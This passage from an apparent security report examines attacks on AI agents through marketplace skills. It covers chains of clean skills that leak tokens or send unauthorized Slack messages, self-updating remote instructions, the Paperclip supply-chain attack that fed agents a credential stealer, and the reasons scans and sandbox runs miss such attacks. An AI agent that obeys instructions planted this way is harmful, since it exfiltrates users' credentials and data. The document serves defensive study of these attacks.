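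### Chains among real skills

Gandhi and colleagues then examined 1,587 skills from 75 of the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. They confirmed two harmful chains and tested them in an isolated environment with fake data:

| Chain | GPT-5.2-Codex | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| A skill retrieves old conversations that include hidden instructions from a web page, and the agent uses another skill to send a Slack message the user didn't authorize | 2 of 12 runs | 7 of 12 runs |
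| A feed monitor brings in an attacker's address, and a diagnostic skill sends the user's access token there | 5 of 12 runs | 6 of 12 runs |

The two skills in the Slack chain share no files, and neither refers to the other. The fixed checks found no connection between them, and only the language model proposed one. The scanner had reported no findings for any of the four skills in the two chains when it analyzed them individually.

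A larger search, reported in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026), found 612 chains among 13,598 skills. The researchers tried to exploit every chain with three models in three agents. With each model, at least 97% of the chains worked in at least one agent, but only 36% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 63% (GLM-5.1) worked in all three.

The results of the two searches differ less than the totals suggest, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of skills. The larger collection contains about 92 million pairs and the smaller one about 1.3 million, so the rates are roughly seven and two chains per million pairs, respectively. However, people choose skills that suit the same work, and those are more likely than random pairs to share files and accounts.

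For the Slack chain, Gandhi and colleagues' scanner recommended replacing the message-sending skill with one that has its own permission setting. The user can then require approval for each Slack message without having to approve every other command the agent runs.

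## What a check before installation cannot see

A scan before installation covers the files in a skill's folder on the day of the scan. The agent's later behavior can also depend on a program or a page of instructions on someone else's server, on a newer version of the skill, or on a condition that never came up during the review. An attacker can use any of these to get a clean verdict for a skill that later does harm.

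### Instructions that arrive later

The heartbeat skill from moltbook.com runs unsupervised every few hours and updates itself. The agent first checks a version number on Moltbook's server. If the number has changed, the agent downloads the skill's instruction files again and overwrites the old ones, including the file that contains the update step.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this as downloading new instructions on every run. The steps they print download them only when the version number changes, but Moltbook sets that number, so the condition doesn't protect users. Whoever controls the server can give every user's agent new instructions within hours, without a reviewer seeing them first. The researchers say the operator could do this, but they don't report that it has.

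Snyk has a detector for outside content that can control a skill's behavior while it runs. It flagged 2.9% of ClawHub skills (about 113) and 21% of the 76 confirmed malicious ones (about 16). The second rate is about seven times the first, so an alert is a reason to look more closely at a skill. It doesn't prove that the skill is malicious, since at least six in seven of the flagged ClawHub skills had not been confirmed as malicious.

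The 21% figure also understates how often malicious skills rely on something outside the package. All 76 skills triggered Snyk's separate detector for suspicious downloads, which covers fake prerequisites.

### Clean skills that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how the skills with 1.7 million recorded installs became dangerous. An attacker copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills, and published it under a look-alike name. The copied skills were harmless for their first six days on skills.sh.

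| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates the look-alike organization on GitHub and copies the repository. |
| 5 July | The skills first show installs on skills.sh. Their files match the originals. |
| 6 July | The attacker adds code to the copied Paperclip program that fetches and runs a remote program. The skill files stay clean. |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a harmful setup guide in seven places. The skills are on the trending list that day. |
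| 30 July | The attacker adds a trigger that fires when someone installs the copied Paperclip program. |
| 1–2 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills and reports them. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub remove them within 12 hours. |

The skill files were harmless on 5 July, so a scanner that passed them that day would have been right. Their contents then changed, but the listings kept the same names and install counts, which helped promote the malicious version using the popularity of the harmless one.

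The main skill files described legitimate tasks even after 11 July. Several skills referred the agent to the central Paperclip skill, which referred it to the setup guide, and only the guide contained the harmful command. The agent was supposed to open the guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and had the agent download, run and delete a program that collected credentials. After 11 July, a scanner could have flagged the command if it read every file, but not if it read only SKILL.md.

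The same attacker put credential-stealing code in two packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, although both packages recorded downloads until 26 July. The skills stayed up for three weeks. This isn't a controlled comparison, because different people watch the two registries, but the skills probably lasted longer partly because they contained directions for fetching the malware rather than the malware itself.

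Some of the 1.7 million installs came before the skills turned malicious, but probably not many. On 11 July, the trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of the skills. Even if those all came in a single day and every earlier day had matched it, only about 300,000 installs would predate the change. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people were affected, because the counters include repeat installs and people may have installed several of the skills together.

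### Running the skill in a sandbox

Dynamic analysis can reveal some of what the files don't show. A tester installs the skill in an isolated environment, has an agent use it for a task and records what happens. The agent is necessary because a skill may contain only instructions and no script to run.

Guo and colleagues ran the skills they generated for MalSkillBench in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and recorded system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. They recorded the calls from every program the agent started and every program those started in turn. They then compared the recording with a list of expected signs, such as a particular file path or server name.

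Code injection left a median of 7 matching signs per skill and mixed attacks left 6, so splitting an attack between text and code did little to hide it once it ran. But the conditions favored detection. The generator that wrote each attack also supplied the list of signs to look for, which a marketplace wouldn't have, and the benchmark excludes attacks that didn't work.

Guo and colleagues report no system-call evidence for the attacks that consist only of text, so the labels for those attacks depend on a language model's judgment. The model's median confidence was 0.97, which does not measure how often its labels were correct.

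Evidence is lacking partly because the researchers checked written attacks by examining the agent's answer instead of the system calls. That makes sense for the 940 skills that target the agent's role, goals or answers, because an agent can give a biased answer without touching an unusual file or server. The other 360 written attacks call for actions such as stealing credentials or uploading files. An agent that obeys a sentence telling it to upload a presentation still has to open the file and connect to a server, and a monitor could record both.

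A recording shows that data left the machine, but it can be hard to tell what the data was. So when Zhao and colleagues checked the skills that SCS had flagged on ClawHub, they planted fake credentials, each containing a unique value. If SCS predicted that a skill would steal an SSH key, for example, they might ask the agent to do an ordinary task with a private repository. If the fake key's unique value then appeared in an outgoing request, that would show the skill had sent the key. A similar marker in a presentation would expose the PowerPoint skill's secret upload, but it would also appear when a legitimate cloud backup skill uploaded the file.

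The security company Zenity built a free service, AI Total, on the same principle. It runs a submitted skill with a live agent among fake credentials and files, then compares the skill's behavior with its description. When Zenity's researchers ran the Paperclip skills, the attacker's server sent them the credential-stealing program, which no scan of the package could have found. Zenity (2026) says more than 30% of the dangerous skills it identified caused agents to download and run files. The company made these claims in its launch announcement, which gives no recall or false-positive rate.

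### Why a clean run proves little

A harmful skill can pass a sandbox test if the test task doesn't reach the harmful step. For example, a tester who used the Paperclip skills to organize some work, in an environment where Paperclip was already running, might never have made the agent open the setup guide. The agent may also refuse the harmful instruction during the test, as Opus 4.6 did with Clawsights, even though another model would carry it out.

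A test can also end too soon to catch an attack. Guo and colleagues stopped each run after 360 seconds, but the Moltbook skill acts every few hours and some attacks need several sessions. A remote server can also send a harmless file on the day of the test and a harmful one the next week.

Repeating the test can catch an attack that works only some of the time, but it doesn't help if the sandbox never meets the attack's condition. The Slack chain worked in one run out of six with GPT-5.2-Codex. If every run independently had that same chance of success, four runs in a row would all be clean about 48% of the time, and a tester would need 17 runs to bring the chance of missing the attack below 5%.

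Zhao and colleagues counted a suspected behavior as refuted only if the run reached the suspicious operation, the monitoring was complete and the predicted harm didn't occur. They counted the result as inconclusive if the agent refused, the run timed out or the operation never started. They state that failure to reproduce a behavior is not evidence that a skill is benign.

Researchers have also deliberately got test skills past marketplace review, so a clean result is even weaker evidence that a skill is safe when an attacker has prepared for the check.

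### Fixing what the agent runs

Pinning a skill is one safeguard that doesn't require anyone to recognize an attack. It means recording a hash of the reviewed files and refusing to load anything else, so an attacker can't replace a harmless version with a malicious one. A user who had pinned the Paperclip skills on 5 July would have kept the harmless setup guide.

The agent has to check the hash every time it loads the skill, because a skill like Moltbook's can overwrite its own files after installation. Pinning the skill also has no effect on a program that the skill downloads, unless the user pins that program too. Pinning slows updates, including security fixes, because someone has to review each new version. None of these studies measures how many attacks pinning would prevent.

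ClawHub's reviewers treat unpinned updates as a risk. ClawHub's audit page *Openclaw Security* covers a skill that installs and updates other security skills in bulk, with no visible pinning or review step, and warns that a compromised skill could reach the user's workspace this way. Another skill that can update everything at once received a "Pass" on 10 May, although ClawHub (2026) cautioned that an unreviewed update could change how the agent behaves in later sessions.

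A self-contained package goes further than a pin by removing the download step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that skill authors put everything the skill needs in its package and leave updates to the marketplace. A scanner can then read all the instructions and code the skill will use. This would prevent a Moltbook-style update and a fake prerequisite, but not the PowerPoint attack, whose upload script is already in the package.

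Snyk's alert rates give a rough idea of how many skills a marketplace would reject under this rule. Rejecting skills with unverifiable dependencies would have removed 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub. Rejecting those with suspicious downloads as well would have raised the total to between 10.9% and 13.8%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Rejecting both groups would also have blocked all 76 confirmed malicious skills, though Snyk's detectors had helped to select those 76. Many of the other rejected skills were probably harmless and had ordinary installation steps.

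### Limiting what the agent can reach

Limited permissions stop a script or agent from reading data that the task doesn't need. They matter because, as Unit 42 points out, a skill has the same authority as the agent that runs it. A malicious skill can act through accounts that the agent is already logged in to.

A sandbox that blocked reading outside the current project would have hidden about half of the places where the Paperclip malware looked for credentials. On Mac and Linux, it would have hidden the 71 of 127 places that were in the user's home directory, including SSH keys and cloud credentials, but not the 56 in the project, which included files of project passwords. On Windows, it would have hidden 52 of 108. These counts are of places the malware searched, not files it found, so the reduction in stolen data could be larger or smaller.

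The user has to set up tighter permissions, such as blocking access to SSH keys in Claude Code's sandbox, and some skills stop working under them. File restrictions also can't stop the PowerPoint attack, because the agent needs access to the presentation to edit it.

Network restrictions can block the download of a remote program and the upload of stolen data. They blocked the PowerPoint skill's upload in Claude's web interface, but not the later leak through a link in the agent's answer.

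A list of approved sites would have blocked the Paperclip attacker's own server, so the later upload to it would have failed. The list might still have allowed the malicious copy of Paperclip, which was on GitHub, a site many developers have to use. Such a list also takes work to maintain and offers little protection when a skill misuses an approved service, such as Slack.

User approval can stop the command that starts the script or download. But constant requests for approval lead users to approve things without reading them or to stop the agent from asking, as in the PowerPoint experiment. Approval works best when it is rare and specific, as with a separate permission for each Slack message.

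A runtime monitor records what the agent and its scripts do during real work, so it can catch attacks whose conditions never arose in a test. A monitor that can block connections stops the upload, while one that only keeps a log helps the user find out what happened. The monitor has to run all the time, and someone has to deal with its false alarms.

MELON nearly eliminated successful attacks on AgentDojo, the best measured result for a runtime defense, but that result may not carry over to skills, which are supposed to give the agent instructions.

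### What marketplaces do after publication

When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal scanning on ClawHub in February 2026, it also promised to re-scan all active skills every day in case a clean one became malicious. A repeat scan can catch a package that has changed, or an unchanged one that antivirus companies or a better model can now recognize as malicious. But if the attacker changes only a file on a remote server, the package and its hash stay the same, so the repeat scan checks the same files as before.

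ClawHub's checks have changed since then. A September 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page lists four parts: NVIDIA's SkillSpector, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, VirusTotal and a risk analysis by ClawHub's own system, ClawScan. VirusTotal was there to supply information about known malware, not to replace ClawScan's analysis. By 25 November, the page no longer listed VirusTotal. It doesn't explain the change, and ClawHub may still use VirusTotal internally. Neither version mentions daily re-scans, so it is unclear whether they continue.

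ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. According to ClawHub, as of May it "does not execute the skill or run runtime probes", so it has the limits of any check that only reads the package. OpenClaw says that audits are not a guarantee and that a "Pass" doesn't replace the user's own judgment. ClawHub rejects any skill that contains compiled Python files, because AI-Infra-Guard can't currently inspect them. A similar rule against remote instructions would be a form of the self-contained package requirement.

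OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that ClawHub also checks daily for signs of abuse by publishers. An account that reaches the threshold for a possible ban can receive an automatic warning, and ClawHub may then act against it automatically if the signs persist. ClawHub can also hide listings while it reviews them. Acting against accounts makes sense because two of them published most of the malicious skills that SCS helped to find.

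Most of those skills are now gone. Zhao and colleagues collected their data from ClawHub on 20 April, and by 15 July they could still identify only 23 of the 627 malicious skills there. ClawHub labeled 19 of them malicious and four suspicious. Under the policy announced in February, it would have blocked downloads of the 19 and shown a warning on the other four.

Most of the removed skills came from the two largest publishers. Of the 75 skills from other publishers, 52 (69%) had also disappeared. The check doesn't show how long each skill stayed available or how many people installed it before it disappeared.

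Marketplaces seem to respond quickly once someone reports a skill. Vercel and GitHub took less than 12 hours to remove the Paperclip skills, which had been malicious for three weeks. After Unit 42 reported the five skills that ClawHub had failed to block, OpenClaw banned the accounts involved.

Removing a listing doesn't remove copies people have already installed. Zenity Labs warns that the Paperclip instructions may survive on users' machines and in other repositories. It advises anyone who ran the malware to treat the agent and the computer as compromised, and to replace any credentials the malware could have reached.
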